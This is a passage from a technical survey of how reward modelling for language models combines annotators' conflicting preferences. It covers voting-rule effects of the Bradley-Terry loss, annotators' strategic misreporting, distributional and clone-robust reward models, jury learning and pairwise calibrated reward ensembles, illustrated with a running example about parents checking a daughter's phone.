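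Wojtowicz and colleagues study a fairer way to let one person decide, called a random dictatorship. The developer fixes each person's chance of selection in advance, draws one person for each question, and gives the answer that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when that person is drawn, and then the honest report is best. They also show that a single model can match or closely approximate the satisfaction this gives each person on average, so nobody needs to run the lottery. For the hundred parents, 70% of the answers would be to leave the phone alone and 30% would be to check it. Average satisfaction would be 5.85, compared with 6.9 if the answer were always to leave it alone. In the worst case, a random dictatorship can lose a share of the achievable total satisfaction arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens when a few people care intensely about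 something that most others mildly oppose. On the four real datasets, the loss was limited.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled training resembles this lottery. If people's utilities are weighted sums of features, and the training questions resemble those the model will face, the trained model satisfies each person as much, on average, as a system that copies a randomly chosen annotator's answer to each question. Annotators who always choose the response they prefer gain nothing by lying. If they choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they can gain by exaggerating, because someone who would honestly pick a response 73% of the time can pick it every time. The result also assumes that the model picks between two responses with the probabilities the fitted scores imply. Policy optimisation with a small $\beta$ concentrates on the top-scoring response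 instead, so annotators can gain by ranking a rival response falsely low, as the two voters did with C, even if their choices involve no randomness.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof learner, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that makes a person's recorded choices most probable. The method estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five annotators put weights of −4, −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a feature. The average is −0.8 and the median is −1. If the last annotator claims 20 instead of 2, the average rises to 2.8 but the median stays at −1. Because the estimates contain errors, the method also computes a range of plausible medians and chooses the policy with the best worst case within that range.

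With $n$ comparisons from each annotator and $d$ features, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided each annotator's comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. The shortfall from the best average is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

so holding the second term constant while doubling the number of annotators takes four times as many comparisons from each. The guarantee also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently, which is false in the example with responses a and b, where more privacy means less protection. And it relies on the median being close to the average. That is reasonable when opinions spread evenly around the average, but not for a lopsided group. If seventy parents put a weight of 1 on privacy and thirty put −3, the average is −0.2 and the median is 1, and recruiting more parents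 in the same proportions won't bring the two together.

These proofs show what annotators could do. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic behaviour less pressing in preference training than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the output is a scoring function instead of one winner. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems. This seems right for contractors, who have little stake in the finished model, but it is less reassuring if a company announces that the public will decide how its assistant handles abortion. Payments can encourage honesty, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

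### Whose views count

When an AI is aligned to one person's preferences, that person can settle what those preferences are. For a group, someone has to decide who belongs to it and why members whose preferences aren't followed should accept the result. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for a developer to follow annotators' judgements.

Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Disagreement is then noise, and the designers can overrule anyone. Annotators' judgements may also be treated as evidence. The developer should then look for expertise if the question is whether a statement is true, but needs a representative sample if the question is what a community finds offensive. In the second case it should also record the percentages, because it is trying to learn how the community is split. Finally,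 annotators may have authority, like a small legislature whose decisions the developer has reason to follow even when it disagrees.

Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such authority, but a group might if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be guided by them. By that standard, the contractors who trained InstructGPT had no such authority. Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting from everyone the system will affect and then choosing representatives, for example by the methods used for citizens' assemblies, by election, or by letting people delegate their say to others. They add that people who cannot easily state their preferences, such as small children, may need someone to speak for them. The hundred parents in the phone example leave out fourteen-year-olds, who would also be affected.

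Even a well-chosen group may treat its minorities badly. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule as binding on the losers, particularly when there are many votes and the losers can win others. The thirty parents who want to check the phone might accept defeat if they sometimes win on bedtimes or homework. A subgroup that loses on every question has much less reason to accept the result, and Coyne allows that a developer may need to give its members' judgements extra weight.

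Wojtowicz and colleagues formalise one possible obligation as a floor, a level of satisfaction below which nobody may fall. Of the three responses, only going through the phone together meets a floor of 5 out of 10. They tested floors on 2,387 annotators' choices between chatbot responses. When they maximised the average, used ordinary pooled training or simulated a random dictatorship, some people ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average satisfaction, and higher floors lowered it more. Enforcing a floor amounts to giving extra weight to the people it protects. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floor.

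### One person can resemble a group

There is a good case that one person is already like a group, in which case none of this would distinguish groups from individuals. Ana cares about both privacy and safety, which can conflict. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) notes that combining several reward functions is in many ways like combining the utilities of different agents. People also disagree with themselves over time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. In every myth, the expert divided the text in much the same places but labelled the segments differently.

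In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). The texts included some on which the first scores had differed by more than 50 points, so the results may exaggerate how unstable people's judgments usually are. This experiment didn't measure preferences between chatbot responses. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' choices often don't express any real preference, and that developers should establish whether a person has stable preferences before working out how to combine them with other people's.

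One person's preferences can form a cycle, as a group's can. Suppose Ana judges the three responses by privacy, by safety and by their effect on her relationship with her daughter, and prefers whichever response wins on two of the three criteria. If those criteria rank the responses as the three parents did, her preferences form a cycle and no reward model can represent them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* assumes that individuals have no such cycles, because cyclic preferences would make it "impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group". *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves an impossibility theorem for combining preferences that may weigh the future differently, and the theorem applies equally to two people or to one person's short-term and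 long-term aims. The remedy for a cycle differs, because Ana can notice hers and reconsider, while the parents' cycle doesn't come from a mistake that any of them could correct.

Ana also has to trade privacy against safety, but unlike a group's choices, hers can show how much of one she would give up for the other. A developer can ask whether she would rather have the model suggest going through the phone together, or toss a coin between checking it and leaving it alone. Her answer shows whether that suggestion is closer to her best option or her worst. A member of group 1 can answer such questions only about her own satisfaction, so her answers can't show how her 1 compares with someone else's 0.8.

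Even a single annotator can gain from strategic reporting. The $1/k$ limit disappears when $k$ is 1, but the result of Wojtowicz and colleagues on exaggeration under noisy choices still holds. Ana would get more of what she wants by choosing her favoured response every time instead of 73% of the time. This matters much less than exaggeration in a group, because it harms nobody else and the developer could get the same effect by trusting her scores more. A group adds a conflict of interest, in which each person's exaggeration comes at the others' expense.

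Conflict within a group raises a question of fairness that conflict within one person does not. If Ana's concern for privacy always outweighs her concern for safety, she has wronged nobody. But any of the thirty parents whose preferences are always overridden can complain. Aligning a model to one person can still be unfair to others. For example, an assistant that does exactly what one worried parent wants may help to search the phone of a daughter whom nobody consulted.

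## Reward modelling when annotators disagree

Training a reward model on the hundred parents' comparisons needed no new code, but it settled their disagreement in favour of the seventy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining people's views, which can amount to a particular voting rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral.

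### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The earlier examples relied on the fact that the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues prove this in an idealised setting, where the developer has unlimited comparisons and each response can receive any score, whatever the others receive. Fix a prompt, let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for annotators to compare, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the chance that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $z$. The Borda score of $y$ is its average chance of winning, $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[P(y \succ z)]$. The loss becomes

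$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is $D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)]$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(z)\big)\big]$$

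where $r^*$ denotes the best-fitting scores. So the win rate that the scores predict for each response, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. The prediction for any particular pair can still be wrong.

Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r^*(z))]$ be the average win rate of a response with score $t$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so is $f$. By the equation above, $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r^*(y))$, so one response has a higher score $r^*$ than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

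Ernst Zermelo published the equation in a 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the theorem for preference training. They added a small penalty on large scores to cover cases where the loss has no minimum, such as when one response never loses. The higher a response's Borda score, the more policy optimisation raises its probability relative to the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation minimises the same loss, so the theorem also applies to it if the language model is flexible enough.

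The theorem causes no problem when Ana is the only annotator. If she ranks the responses and always chooses accordingly, a higher-ranked response beats everything a lower-ranked one beats, and beats the lower-ranked one too. It therefore has the higher Borda score whichever responses the developer sampled. The same is true if her choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. For a group, the order of the scores can depend on the sample, as it did for the 23 voters.

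### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) illustrates this with five people asked for their favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. The table shows how many people prefer each colour to each of the others.

| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Total wins |
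|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five people rank blue first, and it beats each rival by 3 to 2, but red has the most wins across all comparisons. If green's score is 0, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives blue about 1.24 and red about 1.55. These scores imply that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when only 40% would. With $\beta = 0.1$, policy optimisation then multiplies red's probability by a factor about 21 times as large as blue's.

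Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 comparisons drawn from a simulated population with these preferences. After reinforcement learning, the model answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green and repeated the training, it answered "blue", although the population's preferences between red and blue had not changed.

They also simulated three people whose preferences form a majority cycle. The model should have stayed at its reference policy, as with the three parents, but it always gave one arbitrary colour, green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that randomness in training is likely to give one colour a slightly higher reward, which optimisation then magnifies.

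Whether red is the wrong answer depends on the group target. A developer who wants majority rule should get blue, but a case can be made for red because it is nobody's last choice, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support, and mention the old criticism that it rewards blandness. However, the Borda count does not reliably find a compromise. On the phone question, the compromise of going through the phone together wins half its comparisons, while leaving it alone wins 70% and comes first.

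### Taking the majority's label first

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. For the five people, the data would then show blue beating red, blue beating green and red beating green, with no dissent. A colour's Borda count on these labels is the number of rivals it beats by majority, which is its score under the Copeland rule. Blue scores 2, red 1 and green 0, so blue wins. Keeping only the majority's choice therefore changes both the voting rule and the outcome.

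This requires several labels per comparison, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that ordinary training respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, but the majority in the data is then just that evaluator's choice. If a member of the five is chosen at random to label each pair of colours, there is a 40% chance that red wins both its comparisons, a 36% chance that blue does, and a 24% chance that the three labels form a cycle.

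### Hidden context and scores with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of the customers who rate it come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant.

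The annotator's income is hidden context here, but a single annotator's ratings can also depend on hidden context, for instance if her choices vary with the day of the week or if she judges some responses by helpfulness and others by safety.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is then

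$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, a spread of 1 for both responses gives 76%, and a spread of 3 gives 59%. A second version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and predicts the probability of each. The spread is meant to capture hidden context, so it need not shrink as the developer collects more data.

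To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, with no label for the standard used in each pair. They then showed the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

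| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, low end of range | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
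| Evenly spaced values, low end of range | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the first percentile of their predicted range. A response that is helpful but harmful scores well by one standard and badly by the other, so the bottom of its range is low. Without this ranking, both versions that predicted a range chose the harmful response more often than the single-score model did.

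The range also showed that the data mixed two standards. For the mean-and-spread version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. These results come from reward models scoring ready-made responses, so they are indirect evidence about how a finished chatbot would behave.

The hidden context in this experiment was a labelling instruction, which is easier to detect than a difference between people. For a group, ranking by the low end of the range resembles protecting whoever likes a response least. For the hundred parents, the comparisons don't determine which response this ranking would favour, though it might be expected to favour going through the phone together. One range model gives that response a steady middle score and spreads the scores of the other two. Another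 gives the steady middle score to leaving the phone alone. Both exactly predict the observed 70–30 split in all three pairs, so a developer who ranks by the low end could end up with either response.

The method also treats the scores of two responses as independent, so it cannot record that the parents who dislike leaving the phone alone are the ones who want to check it. Capturing this link requires tracking which annotator gave which answer, for example by training a separate model for each annotator.

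### Near-duplicate responses

Removing green changed the winner in the colour example, and adding copies of a response can change it too. Suppose the developer's sample also contains three rewordings of "red", and people have no preference among the wordings. If a tie among the five people counts as 2.5 wins for each response, each version of red now has 14.5 wins and blue has 15. Blue wins, although the group's preferences between colours have not changed.

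Near-duplicates are common in training data because language models generate most of the responses, and a model often gives the same answer in slightly different words. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes that when someone adds a near-copy of a response, a reward model should give the copy and the original almost the same score, and every other score should barely change. The paper proves that standard training does not meet this requirement.

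Their repair gives each response a weight, $w(y)$. Imagine all possible responses as points in a space where similar responses are close together. The weight of $y$ is the share of the space that is closer to $y$ than to any other response in the sample, so near-copies divide one share between them. The loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

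The last term penalizes large scores, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If red, green and blue have equal shares, the four versions of red split red's share and red wins again, as it did before the rewordings. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this loss passes their test, provided people's preferences change smoothly from one response to a similar one. In a small trial, they had language models compare answers to a single prompt, with and without added near-copies. The copies changed the standard model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

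The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity. "You should look" and "you shouldn't look" differ by only a few letters, and a measure that treated them as similar would give one share to two opposite pieces of advice. For Ana alone, the scores would be in the right order without any weighting, because copies don't affect the order that a consistent person's comparisons produce.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

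When each response can have any score, the Borda count guarantees that a response everybody prefers to another will score higher. Real reward models compute every score from the same parameters, so improving the fit for one pair can worsen it for another. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, where a response's score is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. This is like training only the last layer of a language model. They prove that such a model can score a response below one that every annotator likes less, whether it is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a broad class of other convex losses. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say the proof contains one wrong number, but that correcting it leaves the result intact.

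The hundred parents can produce such a case. Suppose the model has two features, how much freedom a response leaves the daughter and how much conversation it involves. Suppose also that the developer adds a fourth response, "check it tonight and tell her afterwards". The privacy parents weight freedom at 1.6 and conversation at 1, while the checking parents weight freedom at −1 and conversation at 0.

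| Response | Freedom | Conversation | Value to 70 privacy parents | Value to 30 checking parents | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the phone alone | 5 | 0 | 8.0 | −5.0 | 1.03 |
| Go through it together | 3 | 3 | 7.8 | −3.0 | 0.67 |
| Check it tonight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check it and tell her | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All hundred parents prefer checking the phone and telling her over checking it without telling her. The privacy parents like the conversation, and the checking parents like the slight loss of freedom. But the trained weights are about 0.21 for freedom and 0.015 for conversation, so the model scores the response everyone prefers slightly below the other. To correct this, the weight on conversation would have to be more than half the weight on freedom. Going through the phone together would then score at least 90% as much as leaving it alone, which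 is a poor fit to the 70–30 split between them. The loss is lower when the model ranks the unanimous pair wrongly, because those two responses have nearly identical features.

Ge and colleagues prove that taking majority labels first makes a linear model respect the majority's ranking whenever a linear model can express that ranking. They also prove that any linear method that relies only on which response the majority prefers in each pair can still reverse a unanimous preference. Their own method builds the ranking from the top down. At each position, it places the response with the highest Copeland score among those a linear model could rank there, and it excludes any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.

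More flexible models can fail in the same way. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. The polynomial counterexamples need more responses as the degree rises, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10, which suggests that more flexible models fail only on larger, more complex conflicts. The proofs do not show how often this happens in large reward models, where training usually adjusts the features as well.

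This failure can also occur with a single annotator. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with three responses in which the model misorders a pair because the developer has capped the size of its weights. Under the cap, the model minimises the loss by favouring the comparisons with the largest feature differences at the expense of others. Disagreement has a similar effect without an imposed cap, because larger weights make the model more confident and so increase the loss from each dissenting choice. Hollender and Kraiczy also suggest treating written principles as the voters. Unanimity is rare among thousands of annotators but common among three principles, so the same failure could lead a model to score a response lower even though it is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

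Two proposals keep the usual style of training. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two responses always differ by the same amount, though the models may still contradict majority preferences. Few real datasets meet these conditions, but a developer could get closer to them by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a small correction to each response's score during training and penalise the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset that recorded each annotator's labels, their linear model contradicted unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often than the standard one, so the standard model was making such errors on real data as well as in constructed examples.

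### Where annotators mostly agree

This is consistent with the practical success of reward modelling, which Halpern and colleagues observe came on tasks where evaluators largely agree. If everybody ranks the responses in the same order, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and Ana acting alone all give that order. Some disagreement is harmless too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks the responses by average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Problems arise when some responses divide people more than others. The amount of satisfaction lost then depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons do not record.

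The theorems on near-duplicates and unanimity also show that failures can happen, but not that they are frequent. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That figure could reflect broad agreement, with every comparison splitting people 84–16, or near-unanimity on most prompts and an even split on a few. The usual test of success doesn't distinguish these cases either. Developers ask people to compare the new model's answers with another model's and report how often the new one wins, which is the same kind of average that training raises. A model that always advised leaving the phone alone would win 70% of its comparisons with a model that always advised checking it, and the result would not show that the other 30% came from the same thirty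 parents every time.

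## Treating annotator disagreement as information

A developer can tell whether the same thirty parents lose every time only if the data show who gave which answer. Developers of language software have usually discarded that information and trained on the majority's answer, which they call the "gold" label. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue for keeping the individual judgements and training on them, a position they call data perspectivism.

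Gold labels can also make a system look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a classifier of toxic online comments that scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 when the evaluation accounted for the annotators whom the majority had outvoted.

Perspectivism does not determine which group target a developer should choose. According to Wu and Bodhwani, perspectivist researchers preserve and predict varied judgements, while pluralistic alignment researchers study what a model should do with them.

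### Error, ambiguity and values

Suppose three parents choose "check it tonight" over "leave the phone alone". One clicked the wrong button. Another took "hides her phone from me" as a sign that somebody is threatening the girl. The third read the question as most people do, and thinks a parent's duty to protect a child outweighs the child's privacy. Their entries in the data are identical, but the first is an error, the second comes from an ambiguous question and the third expresses a difference of values.

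Each source of disagreement calls for a different response. Majority voting corrects errors well. If five annotators each make an independent mistake 20% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the question is ambiguous, the model could ask the parent what she is worried about. Only a difference in values forces a developer to choose a group target. Taking the majority's answer treats all three parents as mistaken, while keeping every answer treats the misclick as a point of view.

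Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separate errors from legitimate variation by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 items by whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. For example, two of them thought "I agree with what you said" follows from "yeah i can believe that", and the other two chose "neither". The annotators then judged whether each explanation was a valid reason for its label. Variation counts as legitimate when the reasons are valid. Automatic methods, the best of which was the language model GPT-4, were worse than people at finding the errors.

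The two rounds took about 19 judgements per item, whereas most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one labeller. The method also relies on annotators recognising a good reason for a label they would not have chosen. They plausibly can when the question is what a sentence means. On the phone question, parents who put privacy first might call the other side's reasons invalid, and the second round would then count a difference in values as an error.

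Errors seem to explain a minority of the disagreement in preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators compared the same pair of chatbot responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had a strong view. The researchers then classified a sample of these disagreements by hand, allowing several causes for each:

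| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

This is good evidence that disagreement is more than noise, although the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes. Most of the causes are matters of taste, where the losing side just gets, for example, a longer answer than it wanted. The datasets contain few conflicts like the one between the hundred parents.

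### Confident scores for disputed pairs

Ordinary reward models do not reflect these disagreements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict annotators' ratings on a five-point scale. Where annotators agreed on the better response, the model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average. Where annotators were split, with strong preferences on both sides, the gap was still 1.34. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, it was 0.86.

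The researchers then tested whether a small gap could identify disputed pairs. With the Bradley–Terry models, it did slightly worse than guessing, even when every annotator's label went into training. A modified mean-and-spread version of distributional preference learning worked better. It treats the scores of the two responses as correlated, uses the share of annotators who called the pair a tie as a sign of how strong the correlation is, and takes into account whether a preference was slight or strong. On MultiPref, it predicted annotators' choices as well as a Bradley–Terry model did (66.4% against 66.3%) and ranked a disputed pair above an agreed one about 62% of the time.

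That is a modest improvement, and the spread does not show why people disagree, because an ambiguous request and a clash of values can produce the same spread. A correlation based on ties also does not show who holds which view.

Tests that use a language model as the judge also fail to account for annotator disagreement. With one widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and in 76% of those on which they were strongly opposed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. If a developer's policy is to have its model refuse whenever a sizeable minority would want a refusal, the model would therefore lose points for following that policy.

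### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues go further and predict what each individual annotator would say. They developed jury learning for classifying toxic comments, and it works in four steps:

1. *Predict each annotator's label.* The training data contain 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). A neural network combines information about the comment, the annotator and the groups to which the annotator belongs, such as gender, race and political affiliation. Film recommendation systems work similarly, but here the network must also handle comments that nobody has rated.
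2. *Choose a jury.* The user fills a number of seats, twelve by default, by naming characteristics or particular annotators.
3. *Sample juries.* The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. *Report the typical verdict.* The verdict is the median of the 100 averages, and a comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1. The user also sees how many of the juries would have decided differently.

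The phone question shows how much the second step can matter. Suppose the jurors' ratings are the satisfaction scores from the original table. With six seats for each side, going through the phone together wins, with an average of 6 against 5.5 for leaving it alone. With seven seats for the privacy side and five for the other, leaving it alone wins by 6.08 to 6. Gordon and colleagues let the user search for the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse a verdict, which they call a counterfactual jury. They also let the composition vary with the subject, so a comment about women's rights could go to a jury with more women.

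In tests on new comments, the network's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The standard classifier's average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed the juries of 16 of them. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the original dataset. On average, 13.6% of decisions differed from the standard classifier's, and the changes fell mostly on comments that divided annotators. The network behind the juries was also more accurate than the standard classifier, so some decisions might have changed even with the old mix of people. The changed decisions were also not necessarily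 better.

On the scale of transfer, this is a modified technique. It keeps ordinary supervised learning, but it requires a record of who gave each label and adds a step between the prediction and the output. It comes closer than a gold label to being target-agnostic in the neutrality sense, because the user decides whose views count and by how much. However, the method fixes the averaging within each jury.

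### Predicting individual annotators since 2022

Researchers have since compared many such methods in LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements), a series of competitions in which teams train systems on the same data. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second edition, which included only subjective tasks, for which the organisers considered training on combined labels obviously inappropriate. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and inferences between sentences. Teams could predict the distribution of annotators' labels, the label each annotator gave, or both.

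The three best systems overall worked out the distribution from their predictions for individuals. The winner, Opt-ICL, was a large language model prompted with as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit, followed by the new item. The earlier answers greatly improved its predictions. Demographic details hardly helped it, though details such as nationality and ethnicity did help some smaller models.

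Individual prediction worked better on some tasks than others. On inferences between sentences, where the same four people had labelled all 500 items, the best system was wrong 12% of the time, against 35% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. On irony, which had 506 annotators, the best system was wrong 29% of the time and the baseline 32%, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the number of annotators made irony difficult. The number of annotators can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm dataset had more of them (872) and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony), yet the best system's error was still a third lower than the baseline's.

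Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well these systems would predict a new user's views, which a developer would usually need to know.

### Reproducing the split without names

Many preference datasets don't say who made which choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a method that needs only the percentages. It trains a small set of reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to one, and treats each as a voter. The share of the vote for response $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

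$$\hat{p}(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this share and the true share of annotators, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses, is at most $\varepsilon$. For the hundred parents, two reward models are enough: one that ranks the responses as the privacy parents do, with a weight of 0.7, and one that reverses the order, with a weight of 0.3.

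Their main guarantee is that a set of reward models whose size is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is always enough, however many people are in the population. The reason is the same as in opinion polling. If each of $k$ reward models copies the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator, the expected squared error on a pair that splits people $p$ to $1-p$ is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 reward models, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, equivalent to missing the true percentage by about 10 points.

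Such a set is guaranteed to exist, but it can be hard to find. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with exact percentages (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP). In practice, they train one reward model on the percentages, train the next on the remaining error, adjust the weights and repeat.

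They tested this on four datasets with models of 8 billion parameters. Two to four reward models were often enough to match the percentages better than any single reward model that votes for one response in each pair. Such a model is easy to beat, because even the best one effectively predicts 100–0 on a 70–30 pair. A Bradley–Terry model can predict 70–30 if one reads its scores as probabilities, and this comparison does not rule out that it would match the percentages equally well. The advantage of several reward models is that each can be used to train its own version of the language model, which preserves the disagreement through policy optimisation. They did not train these versions, but they showed that the reward models in a set ranked newly generated responses differently.

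Matching every pair does not recover the underlying groups. Compare the original hundred parents with this second hundred:

- 40 rank leaving the phone alone first, going through it together second and checking it last.
- 30 rank going through it together first, leaving it alone second and checking it last.
- 30 rank checking it first, leaving it alone second and going through it together last.

The parents again split 70–30 on every pair of responses, in the same direction as before. But in the second group no parent ranks leaving the phone alone last, while 30 rank going through it together last. A perfectly calibrated set could reproduce either group, and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data are not enough to tell which is right. To find out, they would need people to rank longer lists of responses or name a favourite among several.

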